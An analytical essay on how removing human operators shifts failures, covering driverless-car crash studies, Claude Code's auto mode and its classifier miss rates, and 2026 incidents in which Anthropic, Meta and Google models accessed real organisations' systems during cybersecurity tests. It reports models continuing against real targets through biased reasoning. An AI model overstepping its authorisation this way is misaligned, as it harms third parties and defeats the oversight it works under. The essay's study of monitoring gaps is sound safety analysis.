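The figure comes from a survey of crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, describes the method. Researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash scene before it was cleared. They investigated only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, needed an ambulance, and left at least one light vehicle needing a tow. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, and examined the vehicles and the road.

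The researchers then described each crash as a chain of events. The "critical pre-crash event" was whatever made the collision unavoidable, such as drifting out of a lane. The "critical reason" was the immediate reason for that event. It was often the last failure in the chain, so the survey roughly followed the last-event rule. Researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash, and NHTSA acknowledged that the choice "can be subjective in nature".

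In one case, a woman driving a pickup truck in heavy rain lost control while trying to overtake a minivan. She hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. Her rear tyres had almost no tread left. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but recorded the critical reason as a driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions. The crash therefore counts towards the 94%, although new tyres might also have prevented it.

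According to national estimates in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. The vehicle share may be too low, because the researchers could mostly see only external problems such as worn tyres. Of the drivers' critical reasons, 41% were failures to recognise a hazard, 33% were bad decisions, 11% were errors in controlling the car and 7% were events such as falling asleep.

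The same document warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as assigning fault. A year later, the agency's head nevertheless based his 19-in-20 forecast on the 94% figure.

### From 94% to near-elimination

Companies developing automated cars also cited the figure as the share of crashes they could eventually eliminate, according to Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*. That conclusion requires five assumptions:

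- the crash would not have happened without the driver's critical error
- an automated car would not make the same error
- an automated car would not cause crashes that a driver would have avoided
- every car on the road is automated
- the crashes in the survey resemble those in the forecast

It is often reasonable to assume that the crash would not have happened without the critical error. At a lower speed, the pickup would probably have stayed on the road despite its tyres. NHTSA's warning therefore doesn't show that 94% is too high. But nobody tested what would have happened without the error, and an automated pickup with the same tyres might have skidded too.

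The assumption that software would avoid all the same errors is harder to defend. The critical reasons attributed to drivers include misjudging a gap in traffic and wrongly predicting what another driver would do, and an automated car has to make those judgements too. Shetty and colleagues cite an estimate that only about half of crashes involve overt errors such as impaired driving or breaking traffic rules.

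They also analyse a left turn across oncoming traffic when a queue of vehicles blocks the car's view. Even an oncoming driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds can stop in time only at about 17 mph or less. Better perception doesn't help if a truck is in the way. The automated car can still avoid the danger by waiting or taking another route, but then it is safer because it drives more cautiously than people do.

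The survey cannot show whether automated cars would cause new kinds of crash, since it included none.

The assumption that every car is automated matters because today's driverless cars share the road with human drivers. The survey's crashes involved an estimated 3,945,000 drivers, of whom 2,046,000 (52%) were assigned the critical reason. In a typical two-car crash, only one driver made the critical error. If one car in ordinary traffic stopped making its driver's critical errors and nothing else changed, it would be involved in about 52% fewer crashes, not 94% fewer.

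Finally, the survey left out crashes after midnight and those too minor to need an ambulance or a tow truck. Studies of driverless cars usually include both, so their percentages refer to a different set of crashes.

### A forecast that one third would disappear

In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the same survey to examine which errors automation would remove. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the driver's part in each crash into five categories, with more than one allowed per crash:

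- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging another vehicle's speed
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as steering too sharply to avoid something
- incapacitation through drink, drugs, illness or sleep

The study assumed that automated cars would perceive the road better than people and could not become incapacitated. They would then prevent 33% of crashes: the 23% that involved only sensing and perceiving errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation. The other 67% could still happen. Planning errors contributed to 41% of all crashes, execution errors to 23% and prediction errors to 17%. These figures add up to more than 67% because some crashes involved several kinds of error.

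IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the forecast of one-third of crashes prevented is for a future in which every vehicle is automated, sensors work perfectly and systems never malfunction. It therefore leaves out failures that automation would add. The forecast also applies only if automated cars otherwise make the same decisions about risk as people. If they also avoided every crash involving a planning error, they could prevent as many as 74% of crashes.

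### What driverless cars have done so far

Six years later, IIHS researchers had enough driverless mileage to measure the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, as well as two with missing accounts, which left 736.

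They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name, counting "maybe" as yes. Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate, so they compared its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. A ratio below 1 in the table means Waymo's rate was lower.

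| Crash involvements | Waymo, number | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
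| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind clearly show the share effect. Their rate was 40% lower for Waymo than for human drivers, but they make up a larger share of Waymo's involvements (20%, compared with 11%). Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that driverless cars had a new problem with being hit from behind.

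The overall result doesn't depend much on the mix of cities. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is relatively high. If human drivers had covered Waymo's mileage in each city at their usual crash rates there, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

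The researchers' judgement matters more, because they dismissed 308 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if they had wrongly dismissed about 45% of those 308. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the incidents they judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones.

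Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. But across all companies, those percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's total in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human rate.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from where the cars drove. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for both groups, so Teoh and colleagues could not compare the two groups' crash rates on streets with similar speed limits.

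No one died in Waymo's crashes, but the human rate is only about one death in 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence about fatal crashes.

### Why the forecast and the measurement differ

The IIHS forecast a reduction of about a third, but the measured reduction was about two thirds. The main reason for the difference is probably that Waymo's cars do not drive like people. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh as saying that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, "to our knowledge, they don't speed". Mueller and colleagues' forecast assumed that speeding and illegal manoeuvres would continue, although speeding played a part in 23% of the crashes they studied and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

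The measurement doesn't refute the forecast, which was explicitly about cars that make humanlike decisions. The forecast also covers all crashes in a world without human drivers, while the measurement covers crashes involving one fleet that shares the road with human drivers.

Nobody has measured what share of the crashes in Waymo's human benchmark was due to operator error. If that share were 94%, removing drivers should have removed 94% of crashes. The measured reduction was only 68%, so 26 points would seem to have come back as software failures, for a replacement fraction of 26/94, or 0.28.

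Let s be the share of human involvements that would disappear if drivers stopped making errors and nothing else changed. Removing the driver removes all of s, and total involvements fall by 0.68, so the other classes must have risen by s − 0.68. Dividing by the fall in operator error gives

replacement fraction = (s − 0.68) / s = 1 − 0.68/s.

| Share due to operator error (s) | Replacement fraction |
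|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 |
| 94% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.15 |
| 68% | 0 |
| 52% | −0.31 |

The last row uses the share of drivers in the NHTSA survey who made the critical error. If that share is right, the fraction is negative, which would mean Waymo's cars also avoided some crashes that other drivers' errors would have caused. Waymo's cars were struck from behind less often, which fits that explanation, though slower streets could also have contributed.

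The data do not give the fraction, but they do set an upper limit on it. Operator error cannot account for more than 100% of involvements, so if the human benchmark is fair, the fraction is at most 0.32, or 0.40 at the upper end of the confidence interval. In San Francisco, where the reduction was only 35%, the limit is 0.65. For Waymo's police-reportable crashes, then, the evidence contradicts the claim that coding errors simply replace driving errors, but software failures may still have replaced a substantial minority of driving errors.

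Unmasking can explain almost none of any replacement of old failures by new ones in driverless cars. At the human rate, about one ten-mile trip in 25,000 involves a police-reported crash, so preventing these crashes adds hardly any driving in which another failure could occur. A coding agent's runs often end early, so preventing the failures that end them can add much more activity in which others could occur. New failures in driverless cars are therefore much more likely to come from the automation itself or from people's responses to it.

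### Longer distances and more crash types

Waymo's own study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Jang's summary, they split crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives reductions of 96% for intersection crashes, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for those with cyclists and motorcyclists.

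These reductions are larger than those Teoh and colleagues found, partly because Kusano and colleagues' main comparisons are for crashes with injuries. The two studies aren't independent, because both use the federal crash reports and Teoh and colleagues took their Waymo mileage from Kusano and colleagues' paper.

Cyclist crashes are the only type in the table whose measured rate did not fall, but there is no good evidence that it rose. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% above the human rate, but that estimate rests on three crashes, compared with about 2.5 expected at the human rate. The interval extends from a 62% reduction to nearly a fourfold increase. Companies must also report very minor contact with cyclists that people would seldom report to the police.

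Even a table in which every crash rate fell could hide new causes of crashes that replaced some of the old ones, because its rows describe how vehicles collided rather than why. A drunk driver who runs a red light and an automated car that misreads one can both cause a T-bone crash. If automated cars eliminated all the T-bone crashes that human drivers caused but added a fifth as many of their own, the T-bone rate would still fall by 80%.

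Insurance claims come closer to counting crashes for which the automated car was responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study in which Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Its claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those of human-driven vehicles in the same areas. They were still 86% and 90% lower than those of recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the comparison vehicles explains little of the difference.

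In its latest figures, Waymo reported over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

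A long cumulative record can also hide a recent change. Jang points out that each software release alters the risk, so Waymo's system in mid-2024 differed from its system in mid-2023. A new release could make one class of failure more common without much effect on an average over 270 million miles. Finding such a shift requires mileage and crash counts for each release.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

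Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) provide the best-known evidence that automated cars have particular weaknesses. According to Jang, they compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. Automated vehicles did better in most matched scenarios, but they had accidents 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning.

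The comparison includes only accidents, so it doesn't account for how far each kind of vehicle drove at each time of day. Suppose the human accident rate is the same at every hour and an automated fleet's rate is half that. If people do 6% of their driving at dawn or dusk and the fleet does 25%, those hours account for 6% of human accidents and 25% of the fleet's. The odds of an accident being at dawn or dusk are then about 5.2 times as high for the fleet ((0.25/0.75) / (0.06/0.94)), although the fleet is safer at every hour.

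Driving times may explain only part of the effect, because the fleet would need an unusual schedule to produce all of it. In the NHTSA survey, about 6% of human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk. The study lacks mileage by time of day for both kinds of vehicle.

The data also mix automated driving systems with driver-assistance systems, which still require a person to supervise the car. Accidents with driver assistance cannot show what happens without a human driver. A supervisor who becomes inattentive could contribute to these accidents, and that would be a person adapting to the system rather than a driverless car failing.

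Later work gives little support to the turning result. Teoh and colleagues found 61% fewer T-bone and angle crashes per mile for Waymo, and Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars. Jang cautions that the studies differ in the questions they address and the vehicles they cover, so these results do not directly contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's. But they make it unlikely that turning became more dangerous per mile when Waymo removed the driver.

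### Cruise and the limits of Waymo's record

Waymo's results may not apply to other companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco over about one million driverless miles from Waymo and about 750,000 from Cruise, and found that Cruise had the higher rate. Test cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as ordinary human-driven cars.

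Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but lacked the matching mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian and probably caused further injuries. The dragging was an induced failure if a driver in the Cruise car would have realised that someone was trapped and kept the car still. This case shows that removing the driver can remove a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

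NHTSA later announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully. Federal counts of crashes involving automated vehicles depend on such reports, so a company's omissions can make its replacement fraction look smaller.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Waymo recalled its cars over illegal passes of stopped school buses in Texas. The IIHS comparison would include those passes only if they caused a crash. A pass caused by software was an induced failure only if a human driver would have stopped, and human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Waymo reports a total of about 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, but mileage is a poor measure of how often its cars encounter stopped school buses.

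Federal crash data also cannot show how often remote staff make mistakes like the one in Michigan, which was a case of relocation. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the reporting form separate remote steering from remote advice and define both clearly. This would also let investigators count errors by remote staff separately.

During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo cars stalled in the streets. These stalls were induced failures where a human driver would have continued safely. Crash rates omit them too, unless something hit a stopped car. Human drivers can also get stuck or make bad choices at unlit signals, but Waymo cars run the same software, so many can fail at once. A fleet average is the same whether a hundred stalls happen together or on separate days, although simultaneous stalls are more likely to block roads and delay emergency vehicles. Evaluators should therefore record how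 many cars fail together as well as the number of failures per mile.

Adaptation could change the total number of crashes even if the rate per mile stays low. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could add traffic, which could reduce or reverse their benefit to the population, because people might take more trips and the cars travel empty between passengers. At the crash rates they measured, driverless cars would have to travel just over three times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced to be involved in as many crashes.

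## Evidence from software agents without step-by-step human approval

Unlike a driverless car, a coding agent that works without step-by-step approval still has a human user, who sets the task and reads the result but no longer decides on each command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August, in which a language model reviews risky actions instead. An October update extends this default to most Claude apps, but the published data cover only Claude Code.

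### Errors that disappear with the approver

Some approvers click without reading. Others read the command but assume the agent has a good reason for it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. Even a careful approver can accept a series of steps that each look harmless but do damage together, as in Huang's example of 47 operations. Once the agent stops asking for approval, nobody can make these errors, so operator error at the approval step falls to zero by definition, even if the same commands run.

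Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August article gives 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may be right, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. If a user approves 97% of 10,000 commands and 50 of them are dangerous, the 300 rejections could include all 50 or none. The higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, since a user may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

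Many users had stopped reviewing commands before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, experienced users did so in more than 40% of sessions and also interrupted the agent more often (about 9%, up from 5%). If those figures are right, some users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in.

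To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers rejected the command, and the other 86.4% missed it.

Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long. But fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% even early on. Part of the decline may also be due to who saw the late prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them.

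The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on a live product may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people review badly.

### What takes the person's place

Some users remove human approval without adding another safeguard. The agent then carries out every dangerous action it attempts, and there are no false alarms. Others narrow the agent's permissions, for example by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and network access breaks the isolation. Its articles give no miss rate for sandboxes. When narrow permissions fail, the likely cause is a configuration error like the one Amazon blamed for its outage.

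Claude Code's auto mode allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, and sends the rest to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also sees earlier commands, so it could detect a harmful combination of commands that a person approving one prompt at a time would miss, but the published results don't report such cases separately. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

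The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%.

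The second stage therefore reduces false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. If 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous (an invented figure), it prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about two more dangerous actions. It does net harm if a dangerous action is more than about 390 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, and losing a production database could easily be worse than 390 retries. But without the second stage, users would see 850 false alarms in 10,000 actions and might switch the check off.

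The table gives the published rates for the complete check. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Check missed | False alarms on harmless actions | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond the user's authority | 52 | 17% | 0.4% | – |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% | – |
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% | – | 86.4% |
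| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | – | 7% | – | – |
| Actions after ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% | 19.8% | – |

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen the check, which originally missed 12% of Apollo's attacks. The last row comes from a stress test on four kinds of routine maintenance work, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* A Claude model, with some human verification, judged 142 of the agent's 253 actions dangerous. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

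The 17% and the 81% were measured on such different actions that neither is the check's general miss rate. The 17% is also based on only about nine misses, so the true rate for actions of that kind could be roughly 9% to 30%.

Counting blocked actions also can't establish how well the check works, because false alarms count as blocks too. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would include a block even if every action were harmless.

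The check's benefit also depends on the model it supervises. In tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time with no check, so auto mode could lower the rate only slightly, to zero. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. The tests did not include a condition in which a person approved each action.

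### When replacing the person lowers total failures

Let h be the share of dangerous actions that the person approves and m the share that the automatic check lets through. Let k be the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts under the check, divided by the number it attempts under human approval. If failures means dangerous actions that go ahead, then

replacement fraction = k × m / h.

Replacing the person lowers total failures when k × m is less than h. If m is 17% and the number of attempts stays the same, total failures fall only when h is above 17%, so the result depends entirely on how careful the person was.

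| Person's miss rate | Let through by the person, per 1,000 | Let through by the check, per 1,000 | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 170 | 3.4 |
| 17% | 170 | 170 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 170 | 0.34 |
| 86.4% | 864 | 170 | 0.20 |

Reports most often omit the human reviewer's miss rate on the same actions. It can't be calculated from Anthropic's set of 52 real actions, because the company collected actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out those nobody noticed. The ambiguous requests have no human comparison either. If the check's 81% miss rate on those requests is right, it improves on people there only if they miss more than 81% of the same actions.

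The experiment with paid testers does give both rates. The check let through 116 of the planted commands and the testers let through 910, so the replacement fraction is 116/910, or about 0.13. The testers had also let through 110 of those 116 commands. These 110 are now classed as failures of the check instead of operator errors, but the danger they pose is not new. The check allowed only six commands that a person had stopped.

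Based on the same counts, a second look from a typical tester would add little. If the testers and the check missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught six, which suggests that both tend to miss the same commands.

These results cover one clearly dangerous command per session. They do not include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The engineering article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

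When an agent does more work, it can also attempt more dangerous actions, which offsets some of the gain from a better check. Users at the business customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion, k would be 1.25 and the fraction for the planted commands would rise from 0.13 to 0.16. The agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to cancel the gain.

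Who switches to the check matters more. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous actions, 25 occur in sessions with no prompts and 75 in sessions where careful users miss 10%, so about 33 go ahead. If everyone moves to a check that misses 17%, only 17 go ahead, although the careful users are worse off. If only the careful users move, about 38 go ahead. Anthropic's new default leaves existing fixed settings in place, so its effect depends partly on whether people who had turned off the prompts agree to change.

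Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so their tasks may have differed. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions, the two modes would have the same rate of detected serious harm per session.

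### Test environments connected to real systems

Even when no one approves an agent's individual steps, people still decide which systems it can reach. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All three companies used test environments from a contractor called Irregular. The environments had live internet access, which the companies say they did not intend.

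Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and did not limit where it could look for its target. Neither company had checked every route to the internet, and Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. The models also ran without the safeguards of released versions because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities.

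The models responded differently to these conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

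In a new assessment in September, Anthropic placed more of the blame on the models. It found that they had pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

Reruns supported the revision. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. But Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the action.

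The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried and failed eight times to leave it. A working exit might have prevented the harm, and the people who built the test were responsible for providing one.

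Meta's public account is much shorter. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta said the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, and Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that the company promised a full retrospective. NPR (2026) attributed the incident to human error and reported that Meta would not disclose more about what the model did. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the model noticed that its target was real.

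In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues that misconfiguration is no excuse when the stakes are so high, and calls for federal standards on testing and containment. By that reasoning, a developer that hires a contractor is still responsible for containing its own model.

Google's incidents took place in May and became public in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases after realising it had reached real services. Google therefore did not consider the behaviour misaligned, and it saw no need for public disclosure because the three organisations were not harmed. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), a Google vice president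 says the model had believed the sites were part of its test.

Three stops are weak evidence of a reliable safeguard. A model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three cases one time in eight, and Anthropic's reruns show that one good outcome can be unrepresentative. The stops also came after the unauthorised access, so they limited the failure but did not prevent it.

| Company | What people configured | What the model chose | How the company divided responsibility |
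|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open internet access, instructions that denied it, and no stated limits on targets | Two models continued despite signs that the target was real, one stopped, and one tried to leave before continuing | First mainly operational failure, later also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Meta | Open internet access | Used a weakness in another company's service | Configuration error by Irregular |
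| Google | Open internet access and a fictional company with a real company's name | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped | No misalignment, and changes to the contractor's testing process |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that its engineers chose the company name without discovering that it matched a real domain. It says the instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it should find its target. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompts set no limits, since telling a model where to look does not forbid it from looking elsewhere. Irregular also argues that the incident involving the shared name reveals nothing notable about any specific model's behaviour.

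Anthropic's later tests suggest that the choice of model matters. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That scenario differed from the one Irregular was discussing, and simulated results may not carry over to real systems. Even so, human configuration and model behaviour could both be necessary causes of the same incident. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments would have prevented all four incidents. A model that reliably refused to act against real systems would also have prevented them.

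### Where human error enters now

In these cases, people made the recorded mistakes before the agent started. They chose a name, left a connection open, wrote inaccurate instructions and decided what to monitor. Some mistakes arose between two companies that each had an incomplete understanding of the setup. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, and now plans to document each test's assumptions more clearly with its customers.

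A person who wrongly approves a command usually affects one action in one session, while a configuration mistake affects every run that uses the environment. Irregular says its customers' disclosures all stem from the same underlying issue. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic tested auto mode's classifiers on the three incidents from its July report, it found that these automatic checks would have blocked two.

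The cases involve human error in design and configuration, but they do not show that error shifted there from the approval stage. Showing that would require a comparison with similar tests in which a person approved each action. An approver might have recognised a real target, or might have missed it, just as most of the paid testers missed a planted command.

They also can't show whether total risk rose or fell. In July, Anthropic had found six incident runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about 4 per 100,000. But the rate should count only runs in which the connection was actually open and a model had some reason to use it. If there were only 1,000 such runs, the rate would be 0.6%, about 140 times as high. Anthropic's first search also missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts without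 finding another incident of similar severity, but that total includes many kinds of work with no comparable opportunity to fail.

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not give the total number of incidents. The statements by Meta and Google described here do not give the number of runs.

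The timing of the disclosures does not show how often incidents occurred. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, and the incidents that became known between July and September dated from as early as January. Announcements can therefore cluster because several searches took place around the same time.

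## Evidence from fixes to models and their defences

The second stage of Claude Code's automatic check reduces false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. Many fixes to models involve a similar trade-off. A model that answers fewer questions makes fewer false statements but withholds some correct answers, and one that refuses more requests helps fewer criminals but also fewer honest users. Retraining a model or blocking an attack can have less predictable effects, because the training may change other behaviour and attackers may switch to another method.

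### Wrong answers and needless abstention

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. It can avoid this by abstaining, for instance by answering "I don't know", but abstaining is needless if it would have answered correctly.

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After its developer trains it to abstain when unsure, it answers only 70, getting 55 right and 15 wrong. It gives 25 fewer wrong answers, but 5 of its 30 abstentions replace correct answers. If only those five count as new failures, the replacement fraction is 5/25, or 0.2. If every abstention counts, because the user still has no answer, the fraction is 30/25, or 1.2, and the fix does net harm.

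Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes this choice explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies the rule to the example.

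| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score when answering 100 | Score when answering 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | −80 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The more cautious version scores higher at any threshold above about 17%, because 17% of the answers it withheld (5 of 30) would have been right.

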